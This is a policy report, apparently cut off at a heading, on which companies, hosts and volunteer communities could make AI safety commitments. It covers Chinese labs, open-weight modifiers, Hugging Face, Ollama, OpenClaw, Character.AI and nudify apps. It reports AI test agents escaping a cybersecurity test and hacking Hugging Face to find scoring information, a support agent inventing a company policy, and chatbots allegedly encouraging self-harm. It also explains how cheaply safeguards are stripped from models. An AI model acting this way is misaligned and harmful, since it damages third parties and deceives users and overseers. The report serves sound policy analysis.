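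Alibaba and DeepSeek may have been absent at first partly because of timing, since a company approached by a foreign government shortly before a summit has little time to consult its own government. But a late approach can't explain why they were still absent in 2026, because MiniMax and 01.ai joined nine months after the summit, and Alibaba and DeepSeek presumably could have too.

Domestic politics probably explains more. Singer suggests Beijing wanted to show it was embracing AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that fixed red lines could look too restrictive. He also argues that an idea about governance lasts longer in China if officials can trace it to Chinese roots. For example, Beijing launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. A Chinese company may therefore find it safer to make much the same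 promises in a Chinese document.

In Washington, a developer's nationality is almost enough to explain why it has no seat. According to The State of AI, the State Department warned American companies about Chinese models on July 8, 2026, and the Treasury secretary said on July 21 that the United States could sanction foreign models found to be stealing from American companies. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he doesn't want open AI models banned* reports that Anthropic had also accused Alibaba, in a letter to a Senate committee, of the "largest known distillation attack" on Claude. Officials weighing sanctions against a company are unlikely to ask it to co-sign a safety accord. The August framework also appears to exclude open-weight models, which would leave even American developers of those models unable to join.

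Cost is a poor explanation for why Alibaba and Xiaomi are outside the commitments, since both can afford a safety team. It could matter to smaller developers, but the Seoul text would hardly apply to one of them, Ai2, because it mostly makes smaller models. The ATOM Project counts about twenty laboratories releasing high-quality open models in each of China and the United States, and governments would need longer to negotiate with about forty organisations than with six.

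Developers that sign the Seoul text agree to judge how well their safeguards would hold up against foreseeable misuse. An open-weight developer can foresee that somebody will remove its model's refusals, so it has to assess the model without them. A closed developer can rely on monitoring its users instead. The promise is therefore harder for an open-weight developer to keep, which could deter some from signing, although Meta, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute all signed.

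### China's own commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories. Singer counts sixteen of the seventeen as new to such promises, which implies that the other was Zhipu and that it signed both texts.

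The table compares the two documents. The Seoul column is based on the text released by the UK government, and the Chinese column on AGORA's summary and Singer's analysis.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training; red-team for severe threats | Test models rigorously, including by red-teaming |
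| Red lines | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | No comparable focus on thresholds |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below the thresholds | No comparable focus on stopping |
| Organisation | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Set up safety and risk-management teams |
| Security | Protect unreleased weights; guard against insiders | Broader duties on data and critical infrastructure |
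| Transparency | Publish a safety framework; share sensitive details with trusted actors such as the home government | Disclose capabilities, limitations and risks |
| Open-source release | No clause | Adopt suitable safety measures for open-source projects |
| Research | Prioritise research on societal risks | Promote safety research |

Red-teaming, which appears in both columns, means attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses. The two texts differ most in the rows on red lines and stopping. Chinese signatories have promised to have a team and run the test, but apparently not to hold a model back if they find a serious danger. Unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese text has a line about open-source release, which is how many of its signatories distribute their models.

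The Chinese commitments may also matter more than their voluntary form suggests. Singer notes that recommendations and an industry pledge produced by the same alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that ignore such documents risk displeasing the ministry that may later write the law.

There is little evidence of compliance with either document. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese companies on the Seoul list had published the safety framework they promised, nor had five of the other seventeen signatories. By that test, Zhipu (Z.AI), which had signed at Seoul, looked no different in late 2025 from DeepSeek, which had not. Zhipu has since helped Concordia AI write a risk-management framework for open-weight models, which is at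 least a step towards what it promised.

The main claim that companies have complied with the Chinese commitments comes from a reader's comment on *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* in AI Frontiers. The commenter says that DeepSeek and other large companies disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the commitments, and links to a page run by the ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Even if that is correct, the disclosures would be the companies' accounts of themselves. The commenter also says that a supposed second round of commitments was only a work plan, so companies had nothing to sign yet.

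Chinese institutions have added to the commitments without replacing them. The China AI Safety and Development Association launched around the Paris summit in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. City News Service (2025) reports that in July 2025 the ministry's think tank launched an Open-Source Safety Initiative with Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and a United Nations agency. The initiative calls for safety standards, secure open-source infrastructure, responsible use and international cooperation, but these general principles do not include criteria for when a developer should decline to release a model.

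### The open-weights letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 performed close enough to the best American models to alarm Silicon Valley, and the reaction in Washington led American companies to organise in defence of open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, argues that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control over their data and models. Shepard (2026) points out that the letter never mentions China or Moonshot.

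The letter asks policymakers to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. It also asks them to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to deal with unlawful copying of closed models through targeted legal measures, without restricting distillation in general.

Twenty-five organisations signed on the first day, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Reflection and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google signed later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on August 2, and Microsoft reported more than 270 the next day. Microsoft has since closed the list.

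Of the six companies that signed the White House accord two months later, all but Anthropic signed the letter, if SpaceX's signature counts for xAI. Ai2 did not sign either, although openness is central to its work. It may not have wanted to sign a corporate lobbying document. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Z.AI are also absent, which is unsurprising for a letter about American leadership. Foreign companies could sign, however, and the signatories include Mistral, which is French, Siemens and SAP, which are German, and Lenovo, which has its roots in Beijing.

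Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and Anthropic earns its money from closed models. More importantly, the letter places no duty on its signatories. It contains no promise to test a model before release, so signing it is no substitute for signing a safety commitment.

### The argument over open release

Both sides of the open-weight debate can cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face tried to use a commercial model in its response, but the model's guardrails blocked the work. It then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models but still won’t sign*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that the incident counts against relying on closed systems,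 since the attack did not involve open weights.

This is good evidence that an open model can help a defender in an emergency. It is weaker evidence about policy, because closed developers could fix the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version. OpenAI could also shut down the models behind this attack because they were its own, but nobody could do that to an attacker running downloaded weights on rented computers.

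The letter's broader safety argument is that openness lets many people find and fix flaws, as it has with open-source software. The comparison only partly works, because nobody can tell what a model does by reading its billions of parameters, as a programmer can with source code. Outsiders can still run tests on an open model that the developer of a closed model would not allow, and some of the best safety research depends on that access. But the letter does not specify who would pay for the testing.

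Amodei disputes the claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help somebody make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. A supporter of open weights can reply that closed models reach dangerous abilities first, so restricting open ones would delay the danger by only a few months. That delay could still be valuable, but only if defenders use it and the closed models are well guarded in the meantime.

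He also rejects a ban. In the Anthropic statement he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and he notes that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. He wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt. Such a rule would probably cover a successor to Kimi K3 but exempt Ai2's smaller models.

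The two sides are closer than the row over the signatures suggests. The letter's signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and they support rigorous evaluation. The two sides mainly disagree about what to do while the evidence is uncertain. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants developers to test for danger before release. Amodei's position is stronger for open models because nobody can recall published weights.

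Pre-release testing that applied only in the United States would miss many of the most widely used open models. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it too.

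## Communities that modify, host and run models

Many people who modify open-weight models after release work alone or in small groups, often under a username. No volunteer community has signed any of the four texts in the earlier table, and only some have a company or lead maintainer who could sign for them.

### What modifiers change

Merging and compression, like fine-tuning, can produce a derivative without refusals. A merged model inherits behaviors from each of its parents, including any parent that no longer refuses. A compressed copy mostly has the same safeguards, or lack of them, as its parent.

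Refusals are easy to remove because developers usually add them late in training, after the model has learned most of what it can do. Someone modifying the model can therefore undo them without losing much ability. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites a team that stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024 for under $200. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, researchers could tamper with the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

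A modified copy of a model can also lose protections that are not part of its weights. A developer may ask people to log in before they download a model, but a volunteer who uploads a modified copy does not have to. Sokhansanj points out that such copies let users download models without being tracked.

### How many models refuse less

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions suggesting that somebody had altered a model to refuse less. By September 9, 2025, he had found 8,608 such repositories (pages of files, usually for one model) from 1,303 accounts, with at least 43.1 million downloads in total. They were a small part of the site, which held over two million models at the time. One popular Qwen model alone had 38.4 million downloads.

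The count probably includes some ordinary models, because the search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock". To check whether the modified models behaved differently, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of them and to five unmodified models. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. Size made little difference, so a model small enough to run on a home computer could be as compliant as a much larger one.

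Sokhansanj chose large and recent models from each family, so the 80% average is not an estimate for all 8,608. The average for unmodified models depends heavily on one DeepSeek model, which complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. But the gap between modified and unmodified models is far too wide for these problems to explain.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers a later period, from January 2024 to early March 2026, and separates newly altered models from repackaged copies. It found 3,471 newly altered models and 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face. Producers published about 89 newly altered models a month until November 2025. The rate then rose to about 338 a month, after a new tool automated most of the work.

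10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort the repositories and did not check the results against human judgement, so its totals are approximate. The rise is probably real, though, because a separate count also shows an increase. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

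Publication figures are a poor measure of harm. 10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend an altered model. It classified a quarter as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers had designed them for things like fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. The projects had about 11,600 "stars" from GitHub users in total, an average of seven each, so most are probably obscure.

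Some people have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. NPR quotes the head of an AI security company, who says such models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a terrorism researcher, who says police might use one to simulate an attack. A government that asked modifiers to stop altogether would also be asking these users to give up such uses.

### Who could sign for the modifiers

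10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had published an altered model, 61% of which had published only one. An official seeking safety commitments could approach the busiest accounts first, since 22 of them made 31% of the original modifications. But each account holder could promise only to stop their own work, and a newcomer with the right tool could replace them within days.

Some people in these communities would refuse to make safety commitments on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing models' refusals, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI may say and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He is working to keep his tool available in case Hugging Face and similar sites take down the models people make with it. Even if he changed his mind, he could not withdraw the copies of the tool that others already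 have.

The volunteers who compress and repackage models are a more promising group. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, and one of them takes public requests for models to convert. These volunteers mostly don't remove the safeguards themselves, and models altered to refuse less are a small part of at least one account's output. The volunteers could agree to skip such models, or to keep the original licence and warnings attached to every copy. Other people could still convert the skipped models, but casual users would find fewer ready-made files.

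### What hosting sites check and remove

Hugging Face is a company with staff, lawyers and written rules, so it is easy to find someone who could sign a safety commitment on its behalf. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* summarises the main rules. The site bans all sexual material involving minors and anything that breaks the law. Before uploading, users must take steps to reduce the risk that others will use their content to generate certain kinds of harmful material. The company can remove content or suspend an account, and the user can complain by email.

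When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face says it may make the model less visible, ask the owner to make it private, restrict who can download it, or disable access. Its "not for all audiences" label for sensitive content opens a warning that any visitor can click through. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Model Card Guidelines* describes the label as a disclosure tool, not a verified access control, so it would not stop a child.

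A partner company scans models on Hugging Face for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The scan protects the person downloading the file but doesn't test whether the model will help somebody write a phishing email. The thousands of altered models that NPR counted were openly listed, which suggests that Hugging Face does not treat weaker refusals as a reason to remove a model.

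Researchers have studied ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site, much less than Hugging Face. Sokhansanj says that people use ModelScope far less for altered models and that the Chinese government regulates access to such models on the site. 10a Labs left ModelScope out of its count. The published figures therefore give a good picture of Hugging Face but very little information about the Chinese sites.

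### Models made to imitate real people

Civitai mainly hosts models that generate images. Many are small add-ons that let a larger image model reproduce one style, object or person. A volunteer can make one on a good home computer from a few dozen pictures. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) looked for add-ons and other variants made to produce realistic images of identifiable people.

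Civitai uploaders can attach a "Celebrity" tag to their own models. By December 2024, 34,439 models had the tag, with 14.9 million downloads in total. The first appeared in November 2022, and uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Over 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there, so the "Celebrity" tag was not limited to celebrities in the ordinary sense.

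The researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two popular image model families on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 targeted an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women, judging by their names. Fewer than 200 of these variants were on Hugging Face.

Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they had to infer what the models were for. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and some uploaders stated in their descriptions that the training pictures were explicit. But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide their intentions, so nobody knows what share of the models was meant for fake nudes. It is also hard to estimate the number of victims or users from the download figures, because one person may download fifty models and one model can produce any number of images.

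Hugging Face's policy at the time banned content published without the consent of the people it represented. Civitai's policy focused on what visitors could see, so a model with modest sample pictures could stay on the site whatever it was able to produce. Hugging Face had far fewer of these models, but its stricter rule may not be the reason, because Civitai specialises in image models and its tags make them easy to find.

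Civitai's treatment of images of children is better evidence that a site can enforce a rule. The site had signed up to principles against AI-generated child abuse material drawn up by Thorn, a child-protection organisation. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for such material, and Hawkins and colleagues independently found no models made for photorealistic depictions of minors. A hosting site has therefore already made a voluntary safety promise that suited its work, though to a charity rather than a government.

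In May 2025, under pressure from payment firms, Civitai banned models of real people. It deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users then uploaded about 5,000 of the deleted models, roughly a tenth at most, to Hugging Face, the most obvious alternative. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about them. Other models may have gone to private groups, but the ban probably removed many more from public view than it displaced.

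Hugging Face has had trouble enforcing its stricter rule. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models there for generating pornographic images of female celebrities, all against the site's policy.

Hugging Face also lets people run small apps, called Spaces, in a web browser without downloading anything. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined how Spaces enable fake intimate images in *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research group AI Forensics. According to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), seven of the nine image-editing tools tested produced fake nudes without any attempt to get round a safeguard. Nine tools is a small sample, and Bouchaud and Semenzin warn that moderation may have changed since the audit. Hugging Face has more control over Spaces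 than over any other part of its site. It can switch off a Space for everyone using it there, whereas the maker of a model can't stop people who have already downloaded it.

### What a hosting site could promise

10a Labs argues that removing an original model hardly affects availability, because volunteers have usually repackaged it under other accounts. Its own data partly supports the opposite view. One account that held 936 compressed copies, 11% of the total, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data, so anyone who searches the site today will see fewer results, though determined users will have kept their copies. 10a Labs says the models persist elsewhere, but it did not measure how many people still find them.

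Hugging Face could therefore do more than anyone who modifies models. It could look for copies when it removes an original, carry a parent model's restrictions over to the pages of its derivatives, and check the busiest repackaging accounts first. It could also publish how often it enforces its rules. Some laws already impose duties on hosting sites regardless of what they sign, but a voluntary commitment could go further or take effect sooner.

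The site could not promise that users will behave well after downloading a model, or that every upload is safe. It holds over three million models, and for most of them a thorough safety test would cost far more than making the model did. A realistic commitment would have to focus on models with many downloads or dangerous abilities.

### Who can see misuse

Programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama let people run a model on their own computers, where hardly anybody else can notice misuse.

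| Where the model runs | Who can read the conversations | Who can cut off an abusive user |
|---|---|---|
| Inference service | The service | The service |
| Rented cloud server | Whoever rents the server | The renter, or the cloud provider by shutting the server down |
| Home computer | The owner | Usually nobody else |

The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* describes malicious chatbots that criminals built on existing models. One kind used Grok through xAI's service, so xAI could in theory spot the chatbot's standing instructions and revoke its access. Another used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, which the criminals could host themselves so that Mistral could neither see the instructions nor revoke access.

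Most inference services probably have little to lose by promising not to offer models altered to refuse less. Sokhansanj found only one such model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025. Venice.ai is an exception. According to 10a Labs, it paid a well-known modifier to make a version of a Mistral model that very rarely refuses, and it sells access to that version and others like it. As a company, Venice could sign a commitment, but restoring the refusals would remove its product's main selling point.

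### Counting exposed servers

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. The owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting, and many people do so without adding a password. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, searched for these open servers with the internet-scanning firm Censys. Its report, *Silent Brothers*, counts 175,108 of them in 130 countries over 293 days. China's share was a little over 30%, according to The Hacker News (2026).

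The headline number counts all the servers found over almost ten months, not those open at any one time. The scan detected 36% of the servers only once. A core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity, and that figure is a better guide to how many stay open. Home internet addresses also change, so one computer may have been counted as several servers.

Some of the servers may have been decoys. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports that the security firm GreyNoise set up fake AI servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Most of the attackers were looking for weak points to use later. Criminals are evidently scanning for servers too, and an open server lets them use a model while its owner pays for the electricity.

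The count is also far too low as a measure of local AI use, because it excludes everyone who kept Ollama's default setting, and it includes almost nothing about what people do. SentinelLABS could see which models a server had and, in some cases, its standing instructions. It found 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, with instructions for the model to ignore its safeguards. This doesn't show that misuse is rare, because the instructions on many servers were not visible, and a model whose safeguards have been removed doesn't need such instructions.

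Investigators often could not tell who was responsible for a server. Depending on the method, they could not match 16% to 19% of the servers to any type of network, let alone an owner. SentinelLABS notes that a cloud provider can shut down a server, but often nobody has similar power over a computer in someone's home.

The software's makers are easier to find than its users. Georgi Gerganov created llama.cpp and founded a company around it, and Ollama is also developed by a company. Neither company can see a conversation on a user's laptop, but both could promise safe default settings, a warning before a server goes online without a password, and quick security fixes. Users could remove any of these because the code is open, though most people never change default settings.

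Ollama could offer something more valuable, because it also runs a library from which users can install a model with a single command. In the 10a Labs study, 43% of the GitHub projects mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of altered models is used in 30% of the projects, and 10a Labs attributes that family's popularity mainly to its inclusion in Ollama's library. If Ollama dropped or labelled those models, developers could still get them elsewhere, but many seem to use whatever is easiest to install.

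The three most common model families in the scan came from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Meta and Google signed the Seoul commitments, but the commitments hardly apply to the small models that people mostly run at home.

### Open-source agents

An agent is software that lets a model use tools, for example to open files, run programs or send messages, so it can cause harm directly instead of only giving bad advice. Over 48% of the servers in the SentinelLABS scan advertised support for tools, though not all of them necessarily had tools connected. If a server has tools connected and requires no password, a stranger could ask the model to list private files or passwords. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk it found.

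OpenClaw is the best-known open-source agent. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it under another name in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps and works with a language model of the user's choice. By early February 2026 it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a sign of great interest but not a count of its users.

Researchers soon found hundreds of malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public directory, and a flaw that let an attacker take control of a user's installation through a malicious link. Steinberger and the other maintainers fixed the flaw. OpenClaw's licence, like most open-source licences, disclaims liability, so the maintainers had no duty to compensate anybody, and a user who lost passwords to a malicious add-on had little hope of compensation from the project.

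In February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would take over OpenClaw. Hiring the founder did not extend OpenAI's safety commitments to the project. The foundation could sign a commitment of its own, and might count as an "open-source steward" under European law. It could promise to screen add-ons, ship safe settings and publish security fixes quickly, but it could not make users install the fixes. Anyone who disliked its rules could also copy the code and start a rival project.

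### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found only on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. These agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

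Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, blamed the breach on engineering mistakes at his company, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. He also said that the company responded using Nvidia's version of a Chinese open model, rather than the original.

OpenAI had signed three of the four government texts by then. Hugging Face, which was harmed when an OpenAI test went wrong, had signed none and had no part in negotiating them. Governments usually think of non-signatories as possible sources of risk, but in this case the risk came from a signatory.

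### The sale to Nvidia

A few weeks later Hugging Face was for sale. Delangue had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before, and had called the concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI" (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*). In the summer of 2026 he approached Nvidia, saying that Hugging Face needed more resources and greater scale. On September 3 Nvidia confirmed that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion.

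Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face still needed regulatory clearance. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the expected completion date as the first half of 2027. Unless regulators moved much faster than expected, Hugging Face was still a separate company when officials met the accord's signatories on December 3, 2026.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*, Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep its name, continue to host models from different developers and work with rival makes of chip. Nvidia also says its resources can improve the site's safety and model evaluation. These statements about a business deal include no test that a model must pass and no deadline for removing one that breaks the rules.

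Nvidia had already agreed to buy Hugging Face when it signed the White House accord. The accord does not cover Hugging Face before the sale closes, and it would change little afterwards, because it concerns a company's own frontier models. It might apply to the most capable of the more than 500 models Nvidia has published on Hugging Face, but it would not apply to the millions that other people have uploaded, including modified ones.

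The sale could still make a commitment easier to negotiate. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has access to the White House that Delangue never appeared to have, and he would control a site with over 18 million users. Officials could ask him for a separate promise about hosting. But Nvidia sells chips, so it may be reluctant to agree to anything that makes models harder to get.

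## Companies that put other firms' models in front of the public

Most people use AI through an app or website, and the company behind it often pays to use a model from a supplier such as OpenAI or runs an open-weight one. These deployers range from solo developers selling photo apps to large banks. Few have taken part in government negotiations over AI safety.

### What a deployer decides

A language model keeps no information between requests, so the companion app built on Linnet-Uncaged has to assemble a new block of text each time a user writes. The block contains, in order, the company's standing instructions, a description of the character, notes or passages from earlier chats, and the new message. The inference service runs the model on this text and returns a reply, which the app can filter before the user sees it.

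A company that builds an app on another firm's model controls nearly all of the model's input apart from the user's own words. It could build a patient maths tutor and a jealous boyfriend on the same model. It also determines what the character remembers. If a user mentions suicide in March and the app leaves that message out of its requests in April, the model can't take it into account.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sent questions to seven companies that offer chatbots to consumers. It asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm before and after launch, inform parents, enforce age limits, and use what people tell the chatbots. A model's developer could answer hardly any of these questions about another company's app.

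If the companion company rented a closed model instead, the supplier would see only part of what the company does.

| Deployer's decision | Example in a companion app | What a closed supplier usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and persona | The character pleads with users who try to log off | The text the app sends with each request |
| Memory | The character recalls last month's chats | Only the passages the app sends |
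| Age checks | Users type in a date of birth | Nothing, unless the deployer passes it on |
| Tools | The character can send notifications | The model's request to use a tool, and whatever the app reports back |
| Monitoring | Staff review chats that mention self-harm | Its own logs, but not what the staff decide |
| Complaints | A parent asks the company to close an account | Nothing |

### Companion apps

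Character.AI first appeared in 2022. Users give a character a name, voice, description and greeting, and can publish it for others to chat with, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The company trained its own models at first. It stopped after its founders left, and now relies on open models from DeepSeek, Meta and others, as PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports.

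Character.AI is usually said to have 20 million monthly active users. State attorneys general cited more than 20 million in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a blog post on their court filing. But PYMNTS gives 20 million for February 2025, before the company restricted minors, so the number may be out of date. The attorneys general also cited company records showing 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025. Of these, 2.1 million had a declared age under 18, a count that leaves out children who claimed to be adults.

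The legal trouble began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI lacked proper safeguards to stop him forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, and that the app did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. Other families then filed similar suits, as Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Setzer's chats probably ran on Character.AI's own models, because he died before the founders left. His case is therefore better evidence about the design of companion products than about the use of another firm's model.

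In September 2025, the FTC sent orders to Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and to Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used its power to study an industry without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so receiving an order did not mean that a company had broken the law.

That autumn Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. A spokesperson later said this went "much further than the law requires", according to WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026), though some laws now regulate companion chatbots directly.

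In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not public at the time. The Florida court dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement ended the case before any court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

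Kentucky's attorney general sued the day after the settlement became public. In October 2026 he filed an unredacted complaint that quoted chats from 2025 in which characters allegedly encouraged self-harm and starvation. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* notes that the circumstances of these chats are unclear and that the complaint does not give every user's age. Pennsylvania's medical board has alleged that a character claimed to be a licensed doctor. These are all still allegations. In 2025, however, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of another companion app, Replika, €5 million, partly because it had no effective age checks.

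Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. In its filings, the company cites its legal costs as one cause, but the business was unsustainable even without them, as Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

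Two days later, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to make sure any sale protected children and users' private chats. They pointed out that the limit on minors was voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it. They also said it applied only to users the company had correctly identified as minors and did not cover a feature called Stories.

On December 2 the company chose a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, for the app and its models. The company promised in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no under-18 accounts or their data would go to the buyer. Like the limit on chats, this promise doesn't protect children recorded as adults, and the states think the company probably recorded many that way between 2022 and 2025. The buyer says it is committed to the platform's safety standards. The sale still needed approval from the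 court, which had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

A signed commitment to a government could have had the same weakness. A promise by Character Technologies would not automatically bind a buyer of its product unless the terms of sale required the buyer to honor the promise.

### Apps that make sexual images of real people

In January 2026 researchers at the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, searched Apple's and Google's app stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress". They tested dozens of the top results and dozens of other apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. They uploaded pictures of AI-generated women and asked each app to undress them, or to put a clothed woman's face on a naked body.

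Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* counts 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, or 64 different apps, since 38 were in both. The analytics firm AppMagic put their combined downloads at more than 705 million worldwide and their revenue at $117 million.

The 705 million figure is a poor measure of how many people make these images, because it covers every download since the apps launched, including by people who wanted a dance video or a funny face swap. Some people will have downloaded several of the apps. The researchers also counted apps that produced bikini pictures, and some they could not test for free but that advertised suitable templates. The figure does show how widely this capability has reached people's phones, often without their looking for it.

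A separate test supports the finding that the capability is common. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tried 155 face-swap apps and found that 109 could produce nonconsensual sexual images, Indicator reports. Another 16 refused some attempts.

One app in the January survey, AI Dress Up, shows users in different outfits. It had over 10 million downloads and a rating for all ages. When the researchers asked for a nude torso, the app blurred the result and displayed a warning that it had detected adult content. But it also included a "tap to view" option that let any user remove the blur with one tap.

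Bizo Mobile, the Polish company behind AI Dress Up, agreed that the app should not behave this way. The company released an Android version with stronger checks on uploaded and generated pictures, and said the iPhone version would take longer. A deployer can therefore sometimes fix a fault like this in days without training a new model. Many of the other developers did not reply to the researchers.

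After the survey, Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google removed 31. In April the project searched again and tested the first ten results for each of seven terms. About 40% of the apps it tested in each store could undress women or show them scantily clad. The searches targeted that kind of app, so the percentage does not apply to photo apps in general.

### Coding and search products

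Cursor, a code editor, and Perplexity, a search product, offer models from several suppliers. Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, said people had made 780 million queries on Perplexity in May 2025. The figure is old and counts queries, so it gives only a rough idea of how many people use Perplexity.

Companies that build products on other firms' models decide which model handles a request, what files or web pages it sees, and whether an agent must ask before running a command. They can also make mistakes that have little to do with a model's dangerous abilities. In April 2025 Cursor's AI support agent told customers who kept getting logged out that a new policy limited them to one device. There was no such policy, and some customers said they had cancelled before the company apologised. The agent had answered emails under a human name, and Cursor said it would label such replies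 as AI in future.

Cursor could have prevented this by having somebody check replies about company policy, or at least by labelling them as AI-generated from the start. A supplier's promise to test for biological or cyber risks would not have prevented it.

### Large organisations

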